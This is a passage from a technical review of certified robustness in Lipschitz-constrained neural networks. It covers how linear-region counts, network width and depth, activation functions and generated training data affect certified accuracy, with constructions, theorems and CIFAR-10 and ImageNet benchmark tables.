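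The construction takes four layers of two neurons. Every weight matrix between the layers is a rotation and the output weights form a unit vector, so the layerwise bound is exactly 1 and the worst ratio stays at 0.995. The first sort makes Leino's corner, and each of the three later sorts doubles k. Leino's trained networks had a single hidden layer and came close to full certified accuracy around the same corner only with 200 neurons.

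Anil and colleagues describe the same mechanism with absolute values, which are equivalent to MinMax under spectral norm limits. Applying a rigid motion, an absolute value and another rigid motion folds space along any chosen hyperplane, and three folds are enough to produce a function shaped like a pair of square pyramids. Folding suits the arc around a corner unusually well because the arc is symmetric about its own middle at every scale. Several unrelated corners on a boundary don't share such a symmetry, and a fold placed for one also folds the space around the others.

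### Corners with many sides

Leino's d-dimensional corner is the set where max(x₁, …, x_d) = 0. For a point x outside class 0, the true radius is the length of x⁺, which is x with its negative coordinates set to zero. If the certificate uses only the largest coordinate, the ratio of the certified radius to the true radius can fall to 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,024.

The wedge argument extends to this case, where the number of regions needed grows exponentially with the dimension d. Close to the corner, a region with margin g·x can keep the ratio above 0.95 only at inputs within 18.2° of the direction g. These directions form a cap on the unit sphere. In three or more dimensions, the cap covers less than 0.3123ᵈ of the sphere, while the all-positive directions cover 1/2ᵈ, so covering them takes more than 1.6ᵈ caps. Each region fits inside one cap, so there must be at least as many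 regions. With d = 1,024, any piecewise-linear margin that keeps this boundary and achieves a worst ratio of 0.95 has more than 10²⁰⁹ linear regions. A network that lists directions and takes the maximum would need a neuron for each region, so it could not be built.

That is the price of covering the very worst inputs, however, and most inputs near the corner are easier. Add just one direction to the d coordinate axes, namely (1, …, 1)/√d, so that the margin becomes

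max(x₁, …, x_d, (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d).

The boundary and the constant K = 1 are unchanged, for the same reasons as before. In ten dimensions, the original margin certifies none of the cube opposite the corner at radius ε, although 99.75% of it is robust. With the eleventh region, the certificate covers every input whose coordinates sum to at least √10·ε, which is 97.9% of the cube. Using the layerwise bound for the simplest version of this network, which is √2, reduces that figure to 72%. In 1,024 dimensions, adding the same direction raises the worst ratio among inputs with no negative coordinates from 0.03 to 0.18. The hardest of these inputs have 32 equal positive coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Over all inputs, the worst ratio stays at about 0.03, because one very negative coordinate can cancel the sum of the others. The number of regions that certified accuracy requires therefore depends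 heavily on where the data lie around the corner, and a worst-case count can be far too high.

A deep network can handle even the worst case with few neurons. Its first layer computes x⁺ with 1,024 ReLUs, and the following layers combine the outputs in pairs. For a pair of non-negative numbers (a, b), three sorts with rotations in between fold the quadrant into a wedge of 11.25°. Computing the component along the middle of that wedge takes six neurons, and the result is between 0.995 and 1 times √(a² + b²). The 512 results are then paired in the same way, and after ten rounds in total a single number remains. It approximates the length of x⁺ with a worst-case ratio of 0.9952¹⁰, or 0.953. The whole network has 1,024 + 6 × 1,023 = 7,162 neurons, and the layerwise bound is 1 because every matrix consists of separate rotations or unit vectors. On the inputs with all coordinates positive, the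 network has 8¹⁰²³ linear regions, about 10⁹²⁴.

For a fixed number of sorts per pair, the number of neurons grows in proportion to d. The ratio falls slightly each time d doubles, but adding a fourth sort to every pair cuts the loss to a quarter and gives a ratio of 0.988 with 9,208 neurons.

This network certifies only the outer class, since its output is zero everywhere in class 0. A second branch can fix this by computing the distance inside class 0, which is then subtracted from the first branch's output. However, two branches that read the same input have a combined first matrix of norm √2, and the subtraction adds another factor of √2. The layerwise bound therefore doubles, which halves every certified radius, although the true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

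The four-sort network for m₈ avoids both problems because it accepts numbers of either sign. It returns the larger number if both are negative, the positive one if the signs differ, and at least 0.995 times √(a² + b²) if both are positive. A tree of 1,023 copies needs no ReLUs and has 8,184 neurons and a layerwise bound of 1. Its certificates are exact throughout class 0, and its worst ratio outside that class is again 0.953.

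A shallow network can also avoid the exponential number of neurons if it averages over directions instead of taking a maximum. The average of |u·x⁺| over n random unit vectors u is nearly proportional to the length of x⁺, whatever its direction, when n is large. For a given accuracy, n needs to be only a fixed multiple of d. The absolute values create the exponentially many regions. The layerwise bound exceeds the true constant by a factor that approaches √(π/2), about 1.25, when d and n/d are both large. In high dimensions, such a network can therefore certify at most about 80% of the true radius, which is worse than the tree but far better than 0.03.

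Anil and colleagues trained networks with spectral norm limits on nearly the same target, a circular cone whose height is the distance from a point, and scored them so that a perfect cone gets 1. With 512 inputs, three-layer MinMax networks scored 0.72 and seven-layer ones 0.88, while ReLU networks scored 0.46 and 0.49. FullSort, which sorts all the outputs of a layer instead of pairs, scored 1.00 even with three layers. A short calculation helps explain this last result, which Anil and colleagues call surprising. A network can sort the 1,024 entries of x⁺ from largest to smallest and add them up with weights proportional to √i − √(i − 1), scaled to form a unit vector. With only this one sorting layer, it has a worst ratio of about 0.6 and a layerwise bound of 1. Each ordering of the inputs gives a different affine function, so the layer has 1,024! of them.

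### Theorems for arbitrary boundaries

The constructions so far were designed for one corner. Until recently, it was only partly known whether networks whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate the signed distance function for arbitrary boundaries. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that such universality results existed only for networks with a single output. For ReLU networks, the result they describe, from *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025), also required skip connections.

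A month later, Goujon (2026) proved in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* that plain ReLU networks are enough, for any number of inputs and outputs. ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed and bounded set, to within any chosen error. Goujon also verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

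The theorem is compatible with an older result by Anil and colleagues that such a network cannot compute |x| exactly, because an approximation can have a slope slightly below 1. Goujon's proof limits the loss of slope in three steps.

1. It is enough to send finitely many sample points xᵢ close to their targets yᵢ. Neither the network nor the target function can stretch distances, so a dense enough sample controls everything in between.
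2. The network carries each point from (xᵢ, 0) to (0, yᵢ) in J small steps. Each step turns the point by an angle of π/2J and shrinks it by a factor of cos(π/2J). The total shrinkage is cos(π/2J)ᴶ, which is at least 1 − π²/(8J). With 100 steps, the loss is at most 1.3%.
3. Each step is close to a projection onto a polyhedron, which the network approximates by projecting onto one half-space after another. To project onto a half-space, it rotates the space, clips one coordinate and rotates back. A ReLU can do the clipping.

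For a two-class boundary, the theorem implies that more regions can remove both causes of a loose certificate at once. If a ReLU network is within ε of the signed distance function on the set of valid images, the boundary may shift slightly, but any image at a distance r > ε from the original boundary keeps its class. The layerwise bound alone certifies that image at a radius of at least r − ε.

Goujon's theorem also answers a question that Anil and colleagues left open, whether MinMax networks are universal under spectral norm limits. Tanielian and colleagues point out that sorting the pair (x, 0) gives max(0, x) as its first entry. A MinMax pair whose second input is always zero can therefore replace any ReLU, and the rows and columns of zeros this adds to the weight matrices don't change their spectral norms.

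The choice of norm also matters. Huster and colleagues showed that ReLU networks cannot approximate |x| if the limit applies to the sum of absolute weights into each neuron. Goujon's proof depends on rotations, which that limit forbids. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes a related weakness in a 2023 error bound by Jiao, Wang and Yang for ReLU networks with norms of this kind. The bound does not fall as the network grows if the product of the norms has a fixed limit.

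### How large the networks must be

Goujon's theorem places no limit on width or depth, and the construction may need arbitrarily many layers. Size estimates exist for MinMax networks under the other norms. Tanielian and colleagues prove that a network of size O((2√d/ε)^(d²)) can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit cube to within ε. They compare this with Yarotsky's much smaller bound for ReLU networks without norm limits, which grows like ε⁻ᵈ·ln(1/ε). The difference could have meant that controlling the Lipschitz constant requires a much larger network.

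Keeping the layerwise bound from growing apparently doesn't make the number of parameters grow faster as the error shrinks. In *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) construct MinMax networks that approximate functions of q variables with smoothness α, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. For α of at least 1, the networks reach error ε with about ε^(−q/α) parameters and a layerwise bound that does not grow as ε shrinks. For α above 1, they show that this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors among networks whose complexity grows in the same way.

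The theorem keeps the layerwise bound below some constant but doesn't guarantee that the constant is 1, and a larger bound shrinks every certified radius in proportion. Signed distance functions also generally have creases, as on the diagonal inside class 0 in Leino's example, so they belong to the case α = 1. In that case, the theorem guarantees a constant bound only for networks of fixed width and a depth of about ε⁻q. For wider networks, it allows the bound to grow with the width w like w^(1−1/q). This growth resembles the trouble with listing many directions in one layer, though it is a limitation of the proof and may not apply to the networks themselves.

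The rates are hopeless for images if taken literally. When α = 2, halving the error doubles the number of parameters for two inputs, but multiplies it by 2¹⁵³⁶ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The corner with 1,024 sides needed only about 8,000 neurons because it is highly structured, and the general theorems assume no such structure. Whether the boundary between cats and dogs is closer to the structured corner or to the general case is an empirical question.

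### The law of robustness

Leino presents the regions needed for tight certificates as an addition to what a model already needs to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke derived that earlier requirement in 2021 and called it a universal law of robustness. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs more closely than the noise level, then under mild assumptions its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of √(nd/p). Fitting the labels at all takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 dimensions each, nd is about 154 million. However, real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the relevant d may be much smaller.

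For a finite training set, smooth fitting and certification are the same task. If a two-class score with a known Lipschitz constant K equals 1 or −1 at every training example, the margin there is 1 and the certificate has radius 1/K. Leino therefore overstates the difference here by saying that a smooth fit of this kind "is not sufficient for certification" and that tight certificates need further capacity. Leino's max(x₁, x₂) leaves robust examples uncertified because its value differs between examples at the same distance from the boundary, so it isn't a smooth fit to labels of 1 and −1. The need for further capacity applies to inputs outside the training set, where the level sets have to follow the boundary without labels to constrain them.

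The law also concerns the number of parameters rather than the number of regions. The tree for the corner with 1,024 sides has about 10⁹²⁴ regions, but it repeats the same few rotations in every pair and could not fit arbitrary labels on even a small data set, so adding regions alone is not enough to satisfy the law. A model can also have nd parameters and very few regions near any particular corner, so satisfying the law does not ensure that a network has regions where they are needed for its certificates.

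## Controlled experiments on width and activation function

A few regions can in theory round a corner, but training may not find them. Leino tested this by training networks of three widths on two-dimensional data placed around the corner max(x₁, x₂) = 0. Other researchers have changed the activation function instead of the width, but few measured certified accuracy.

### Three widths around one corner

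In Leino's data, the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0 separates the two classes and makes every example robust at radius ε. The examples of class 0 lie where both coordinates are negative, at least ε from this boundary. The examples of class 1 follow the boundary on the other side at distance ε, curving around its corner in a quarter circle. Along the two straight arms, the classes are exactly 2ε apart. The two-neuron network that Leino wrote by hand has this boundary, but its certified radius falls to 0.707ε in the middle of the quarter circle.

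Leino then trained networks with one hidden MinMax layer of 2, 20 or 200 neurons using GloRo, which gives the network an extra class. Brau and colleagues explain that this class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. The extra class has the highest score whenever the certified radius is below ε, so training the network to choose the correct class also trains it to reach a certified radius of at least ε. Leino trained each network for 64 epochs in batches of 128, raising ε to its final value of 0.5 during the first half and lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to zero during the second.

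With 20 neurons, certified accuracy was higher than for the hand-written network. Only the network with 200 neurons came close to 100%.

Leino reports neuron counts, which are simple to convert to region counts for a network with one hidden layer. Each MinMax pair switches from one linear function to another along a single line, and a line can cross a quarter circle at most twice.

| Hidden neurons | Dividing lines | Most regions in the plane | Most pieces along the quarter circle |
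|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 56 | 21 |
| 200 | 100 | 5,051 | 201 |

A hundred times as many neurons allow about 2,500 times as many regions, but only 67 times as many pieces where they matter for the certificate. The trained networks probably had close to the maximum number of regions, since almost any choice of weights in a single layer produces the maximum. Most of those regions would have been far from the corner.

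The experiment is small: Leino reports one network of each width and no repeated runs. The width at which certified accuracy approaches 100% could be anywhere between 20 and 200 neurons. Leino also warns that extrapolating from this example to real tasks is difficult.

### Small networks flattened the corner

When a network was too small to round the level sets, training tended to widen the corner instead, which makes certification easier. If the boundary turns by an angle β where two flat pieces meet, the lowest ratio of certified to true radius outside the corner is cos(β/2), assuming the level sets run parallel to the boundary. Reducing the turn from 90° to 60° raises this ratio from 0.707 to 0.866. But the boundary then no longer runs midway between the classes, so some examples lie too close to it or on the wrong side.

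Leino concludes that a lack of capacity may show up as lower accuracy instead of as robust examples without certificates. Certified networks do have lower ordinary accuracy than other networks, but this could have other causes. The effect Leino describes also makes looseness hard to measure, because comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack reveals robust examples that a method failed to certify, but not examples that lost their robustness because training flattened a corner.

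Changing the corner isn't always harmful. Leino's 200-neuron network also learned a boundary somewhat different from the one used to make the data, but with the same margin. This is possible because the classes are further apart at the corner than along its arms. The nearest class 0 position on the diagonal, (−ε, −ε), is about 2.41ε from the middle of the quarter circle.

### Why 200 neurons, when four are enough?

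This extra space makes the task much easier than rounding every level set. Take the margin

max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + 0.35ε).

This function has three linear regions and a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its boundary cuts off the corner with a short diagonal edge. For class 0, the first two terms are at most −ε and the third is at most −1.06ε. An example of class 1 either has a coordinate of at least ε or lies in the positive quadrant at least ε from the origin, where the third term is at least 1.05ε. So the certificate covers every example at radius ε. A MinMax network with two layers of two neurons can compute this function by sorting the coordinates, rotating and shifting the result, and sorting again, and the network's layerwise bound is exactly 1.

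Leino's networks had only one hidden layer. There, every bend runs along a whole line, so a bend outside the corner continues inside it. A single layer of four MinMax neurons can still solve the task if the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. With z = x + (ε, ε) and s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, it can compute

max(z₁, s) + max(z₂, s) − s − ε,

which has four regions and a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the layerwise bound of this network is about 1.05 even with well-scaled weights, so examples exactly ε from the boundary get a certified radius of only 0.95ε.

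Extra width can't remove this problem completely. Suppose a network with one hidden MinMax layer has a layerwise bound of 1 and certifies all the examples along both arms at radius ε. Its margin must rise at a rate of 1 in the direction of x₁ across one arm and in the direction of x₂ across the other. Let W be the first weight matrix and w the output weights of the margin, both scaled to norm 1. The gradient at any input is Wᵀu, where u is w with some of its pairs swapped. The margin can reach the full rate on both arms only if the columns of W are u₁ and u₂, the versions of w that apply on the two arms, and these are perpendicular. However the pairs are swapped, (u₁ + u₂)·u is at most 1, its value at u = u₁, so the margin rises along the diagonal at a rate of at most 1/√2. Starting from −ε at (−ε, −ε), it reaches at most 0.707ε in the middle of the quarter circle, which is no better than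 with two neurons.

The widest network could still come close to 100%, presumably because few sampled examples were exactly ε from the boundary. A little slack along the arms would also let the four-neuron layer succeed, so the layerwise bound probably isn't the whole explanation.

Optimization may account for much of the rest. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, training needed 108 neurons to find a function with only four pieces. The loss may matter too, because cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins on examples that already have a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe later losses that focus training on other examples, including logit annealing, which reduces the reward for examples whose margin is already large.

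Leino's experiment changes only the width, so it can't separate these causes. Training a network with two hidden layers, or certifying the 20-neuron network with its exact Lipschitz constant, would help separate them. The experiment shows that width helped in one setting, but the task does not require thousands of regions.

### Activations with more pieces

Giving each neuron more bends also allows more regions. Prach and Lampert did this with the N-activation, whose slope changes from 1 to −1 and back to 1 at two learned breakpoints. They had proved that networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can represent some functions of one variable with the N-activation that they can't represent with MinMax.

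To test whether this matters in training, they fitted networks to one such function, a zigzag with three pieces, using 1,000 points between −3 and 3. Each network had three layers of width 40. After 1,000 epochs, the MinMax, ReLU and absolute-value networks still had the wrong shape, while the N-activation network matched the target closely.

They then trained convolutional networks on three image datasets, using three methods (AOL, CPL and SOC) that keep the linear layers' Lipschitz constants at or below 1. The table lists certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with the MinMax result before the N-activation result.

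| Dataset | AOL | CPL | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.6% → 60.7% | 62.2% → 63.0% | 62.3% → 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4% → 30.6% | 31.1% → 31.2% | 31.2% → 30.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.8% → 20.9% | 19.0% → 19.3% | 17.2% → 18.1% |

The N-activation did better in seven of the nine comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points. At a radius of 1, where certified accuracy was at most 5.1%, it was never worse, but it was better by no more than 0.2 points. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small may be noise.

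A layer of n neurons with N-activations can bend along 2n hyperplanes, compared with n/2 for a MinMax layer of the same width, so it can divide a line into almost four times as many pieces when n is large. If certified accuracy were limited mainly by the number of possible regions, N-activations would probably have produced a larger gain over MinMax. This evidence is indirect, however, because Prach and Lampert did not count regions. They also started the N-activation at values that make it equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation, so training may have added few bends.

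Those starting values mattered far more than the choice of activation. With AOL layers on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60.7% with the MinMax-like start, 56.8% with random values and 51.2% when every neuron started as the identity. With CPL layers, which are already nonlinear, the identity start did as well as the MinMax-like one. Prach and Lampert conclude that limited expressiveness may not matter much in practice. They add that fitting the training data generally seems harder for these networks than generalizing from it. Leino's main worry about extra capacity, by contrast, is that a network will round corners near its training examples but not near new ones.

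Other researchers let each neuron learn its activation function as a linear spline, a chain of straight pieces. In *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022) proved that, under the same weight limits, no other activation that acts on one neuron at a time lets networks approximate a larger class of functions than three-piece splines do. A deep enough spline network can therefore approximate any function that a network with smooth activations can under those limits, though the smooth network could need fewer neurons.

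In *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022) trained networks with learned spline activation functions. One task was to fit the curve sin(7πx)/(7π). Spline networks with four layers of width 10 fitted it better than networks with other activations, which had seven to ten layers of width 20 to 50. Each result covered 25 runs.

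The advantage of splines over sorting activations nearly vanished on images. In one test, networks had to separate real MNIST digits from generated ones as far as possible without exceeding a Lipschitz constant of 1. With seven layers, the average separation was 1.439 for splines, 1.436 for sorting activations and 0.960 for ReLU. The large difference was between ReLU and the two activations that can preserve gradient length, not between activations with few and many pieces.

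Ducotterd and colleagues also trained networks to remove noise from photographs, and counted the pieces in each neuron's learned activation, a spline with up to 50 pieces. Without a penalty on bends, neurons used an average of 8 to 9 pieces. A moderate penalty reduced the average to between 1.07 and 1.44, so most neurons were linear, although a few still used three or more pieces. The images were as good as those produced without it. None of these experiments measured certified accuracy.

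### Networks that output a distance

Leino's remedy is meant to make the margin follow distance to the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (2023), pursued the same goal by controlling the gradient. The signed distance function has a gradient of length 1 wherever it is differentiable. They proved a partial converse: if a function is smooth with a gradient of length 1 on an open set containing its boundary, it equals the signed distance near that boundary.

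Their networks combine orthogonal weight matrices with activations that preserve gradient length. In the last layer, the weight vectors of any two classes differ by a vector of length 1. The difference between any two class scores therefore has a gradient of length exactly 1 almost everywhere, which makes the layerwise bound tight. They report that the absolute value can replace activations that need more computation without a significant loss of accuracy.

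This doesn't solve the problem at corners, where a piecewise-linear network is not smooth and the theorem doesn't apply. Leino's max(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except on the diagonal, yet its certificates outside the corner are loose. Controlling the gradient's length, as the design does, doesn't round a corner because rounding requires the gradient to change direction.

Changing the training objective can supply that missing information. *Pay attention to your loss* used correct distances as training targets, but *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) instead trains the network to separate the data from artificial points meant to fill the rest of the space, leaving a gap of 2ε. With a suitable loss, the best solution with a Lipschitz constant of 1 yields the signed distance function. However, samples can't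 fill the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) trains a network to learn distances to geometric shapes in two or three dimensions. The network has 20 layers of width 128 and about 330,000 parameters. Its layers, of a type called SLL, normally use ReLUs, so a network meant to represent distance need not have a smooth activation.

### Smooth activations

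Leino proposes designing activations that allow curved level sets and preserve gradient length. For an activation that acts on one neuron at a time, these aims conflict. As Brau, Rossolini and colleagues point out, preserving gradient length requires slopes of 1 or −1. A smooth function can't jump between the two, so its graph must be a straight line. An activation that acts on several neurons at once has the same problem if it has as many outputs as inputs, because a smooth map that preserves the length of every gradient is a rigid motion.

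Common smooth activations have a drawback because their slopes differ from 1 at most inputs. The tanh function has slope 1 only at zero and flattens on both sides. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant from 1, a value in earlier literature, to 1/4. Using the old value would inflate the layerwise bound by a factor of four for every sigmoid layer. GELU, a popular activation in language models, has a slope greater than 1 at some inputs.

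An activation that merges neurons can be curved and still preserve gradient length. One example is √(a² + b²), which Hu and colleagues use for pooling and which can round Leino's corner exactly. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, where the function has a sharp point.

Smoothness alone is not enough. Suppose we smooth the maximum in Leino's network by using

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + ½·√((x₁ − x₂)² + s²),

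where a larger s gives a rounder corner. Every level set is now a smooth curve, but they are all copies of the same curve, shifted along the diagonal. Level sets of the true distance become rounder further from the corner. At (t, t), outside class 0, the margin is t + s/2 and the true radius is √2·(t + s/2). The slope approaches 1 far from the diagonal, so K = 1 and the ratio is still 0.707, however large s is. A useful activation needs the right kind of curvature.

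Smooth networks do allow larger certificates by another method. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the gradient at the input and a limit on how fast it can change. If the gradient of the margin has length g at x and Lipschitz constant M, the prediction holds up to the radius r at which g·r + M·r²/2 equals the margin. With a margin of 1, g = 0.5 and M = 0.2, this radius is 1.53, whereas a global Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of only 1. A ReLU network can't use this formula across a bend, because its gradient jumps there. Since the gain comes from a different certificate, it would not be evidence that smooth level sets improve the ordinary Lipschitz certificate.

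Direct evidence on Leino's proposal is still missing. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) uses ELU, a partly curved activation, in networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, but to make a repeated computation converge, not to certify predictions. The older network it compares against uses ReLU and lacks the Lipschitz constraint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation. No controlled comparison of smooth and piecewise-linear activations for certified accuracy appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need to change only the activation's curvature while keeping gradient preservation, network size and the loss the same.

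## Benchmark results for larger Lipschitz networks

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the roughly 60% that Leino reported in January 2023, and the best networks are now much larger. This is consistent with the proposal that extra capacity tightens certificates. But the newer networks also differ in design, loss and training data, and their developers did not count linear regions.

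Four networks account for most of the progress. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023) introduced LiResNet, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino et al., 2023) extended it with more layers. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang et al., 2025) introduced BRONet, and Hu et al. (2026) introduced LipNeXt.

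Most of these results use a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that size could shift one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 of 255 brightness levels, or all of them by about 0.65 of a level. "Generated images" in the table are extra training images from a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
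|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo network (2021) | 2M | no | 77.0% | 60.0% | – |
| LiResNet | 5M | no | 78.7% | 64.4% | – |
| LiResNet | 49M | no | 81.3% | 66.9% | – |
| LiResNet | 49M | yes | 82.1% | 70.1% | – |
| Extended LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| Extended LiResNet | 83M | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.5% |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
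| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Size alone explains little of the differences in certified accuracy. The smallest LiResNet, with 5 million parameters, has the same certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 as CPL, an earlier network with 236 million. Making LiResNet ten times larger added only 2.5 percentage points.

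### Depth helped only after a change of design

Before LiResNet, deeper certified networks often did worse than shallow ones. Ordinary deep networks use residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. If g has a Lipschitz constant of K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) can point the same way when g stretches its input most. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If K is 1 and x and g(x) are always perpendicular, the block stretches its input by √2, but the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the layerwise bound becomes 64 times too large, which makes every certified radius 64 times too small.

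In LiResNet, g is a single convolution, so the block x + g(x) is linear and its Lipschitz constant is easy to compute directly. A MinMax activation follows each block. Hu and colleagues compared this design with two others at three depths, using 256 channels per convolutional layer, the same loss and no generated images. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional network | Ordinary residual network | LiResNet |
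|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

A LiResNet block can be rewritten as one ordinary convolution, so a plain convolutional network with the same layout can compute any function that a LiResNet can. The two designs therefore have the same maximum region count. With 12 blocks, LiResNet's certified accuracy was still seven points higher, which Hu and colleagues attribute to easier training. Even for LiResNet, tripling the depth added only 1.1 points.

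Lai and colleagues, who developed BRONet, saw similarly small gains in an older design called LipConvNet. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At the smallest width, increasing the depth from 5 to 20 layers raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.1% to 35.7%. Keeping five layers and doubling the width raised it to 36.2%.

### Extra layers worked better with extra data

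The extended LiResNet has eight more dense layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Hu and colleagues added their changes one at a time, always with some generated images in the training data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 started at 70.0%, and the dense layers raised it to 73.4%. Making their weight matrices orthogonal, so that they preserve the length of every vector, raised it to 75.6%. More and better generated images raised it to 78.1%. Sixteen dense layers were only 0.3 points better than eight.

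They also trained the finished network on different mixtures of real and generated images.

| Real to generated images in each batch | CIFAR-10 at 36/255 | CIFAR-100 at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Generated images added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100 without any change to the network, more than all the architectural changes combined.

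The extra layers also seem to have raised certified accuracy more when generated images were added to the training data. Without generated images, the 49-million-parameter LiResNet reached 66.9% and the extended one reached 69.2%, a difference of 2.3 points. With the original set of generated images, the difference was 5.6 points. The figures without generated images come from separate papers, so training details may explain part of the change in the difference.

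Generated images can also bring in outside information. Hu and colleagues discarded images that did not match their labels, using a classifier first trained on 940 million other photographs. This filter added less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100, so it accounts for little of the improvement.

### Width and depth on ImageNet

LipNeXt provides a better test of the effect of size because Hu and colleagues varied the width and depth of one design over a wide range. They used 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, no generated images, and a certification radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius. Each layer contains two square weight matrices, so multiplying the depth by 16 adds as many parameters as multiplying the width by 4. The parameter counts below are approximate.

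| Parameters | Certified accuracy at depth 32 | Certified accuracy at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 64M | 22.9% (width 1,024) | 22.4% (depth 8) |
| 128M | 24.5% (width 1,456) | 24.7% (depth 16) |
| 256M | 26.2% (width 2,048) | 26.2% (depth 32) |
| 512M | 28.2% (width 2,896) | 26.9% (depth 64) |
| 1B | 30.0% (width 4,096) | 26.8% (depth 128) |

Larger networks certified more images. Up to 256 million parameters, adding width and adding depth helped almost equally. Beyond that, width helped more, and adding layers past 64 brought no gain.

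The maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, so it predicts a larger gain from depth than from width. LipNeXt's default activation replaces three-quarters of the values in each layer with their absolute values, which gives each of those neurons one bend. Each layer therefore multiplies Qi and colleagues' bound on the number of pieces along a straight line by about three-quarters of the width. For the neurons at a single position in the image, the bound grows from 10⁹² to 10¹¹² as width increases, and from 10²⁵ to 10⁴⁰⁸ as depth increases. Certified accuracy rose by 7.1 points with the increase in width and by 4.4 points with the increase in depth.

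Hu and colleagues also compared networks that all had about one billion parameters.

| Depth | Width | Bound on pieces along a line | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 10³⁰ | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 10⁵⁸ | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 10¹¹² | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 10²¹⁴ | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 10⁴⁰⁸ | 28.9% |

The bound on the region count increases by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but certified accuracy changes by at most 1.4 points and peaks in the middle of the range. The maximum region count is therefore a poor predictor of certified accuracy for this design, and the number of parameters is a better one.

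The network in the last row has the same depth and width as the deepest network in the previous table, but its certified accuracy is 28.9% here and 26.8% there. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, accuracy did not level off after 64 layers, though extra width would still have been a better use of a billion parameters than extra depth.

Typical region counts explain these results no better than the maximum does. Hanin and Rolnick found about one region per neuron along a line in random networks. By that estimate, increasing LipNeXt's depth from 8 to 128 layers would multiply its region count along a line by 16, and increasing its width from 1,024 to 4,096 would multiply it by 4, yet the added width produced the larger gain. Nobody has measured LipNeXt's actual counts, which could differ from these estimates.

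Most of the gain in certified accuracy from width came from classifying more images correctly. Ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, while the share of correctly classified images that received a certificate rose only from 56.5% to 58.0%. If that share had stayed at 56.5%, certified accuracy would still have reached 29.2%. This doesn't rule out tighter certificates, because the images that only the wider network classifies correctly are probably harder and closer to the decision boundary.

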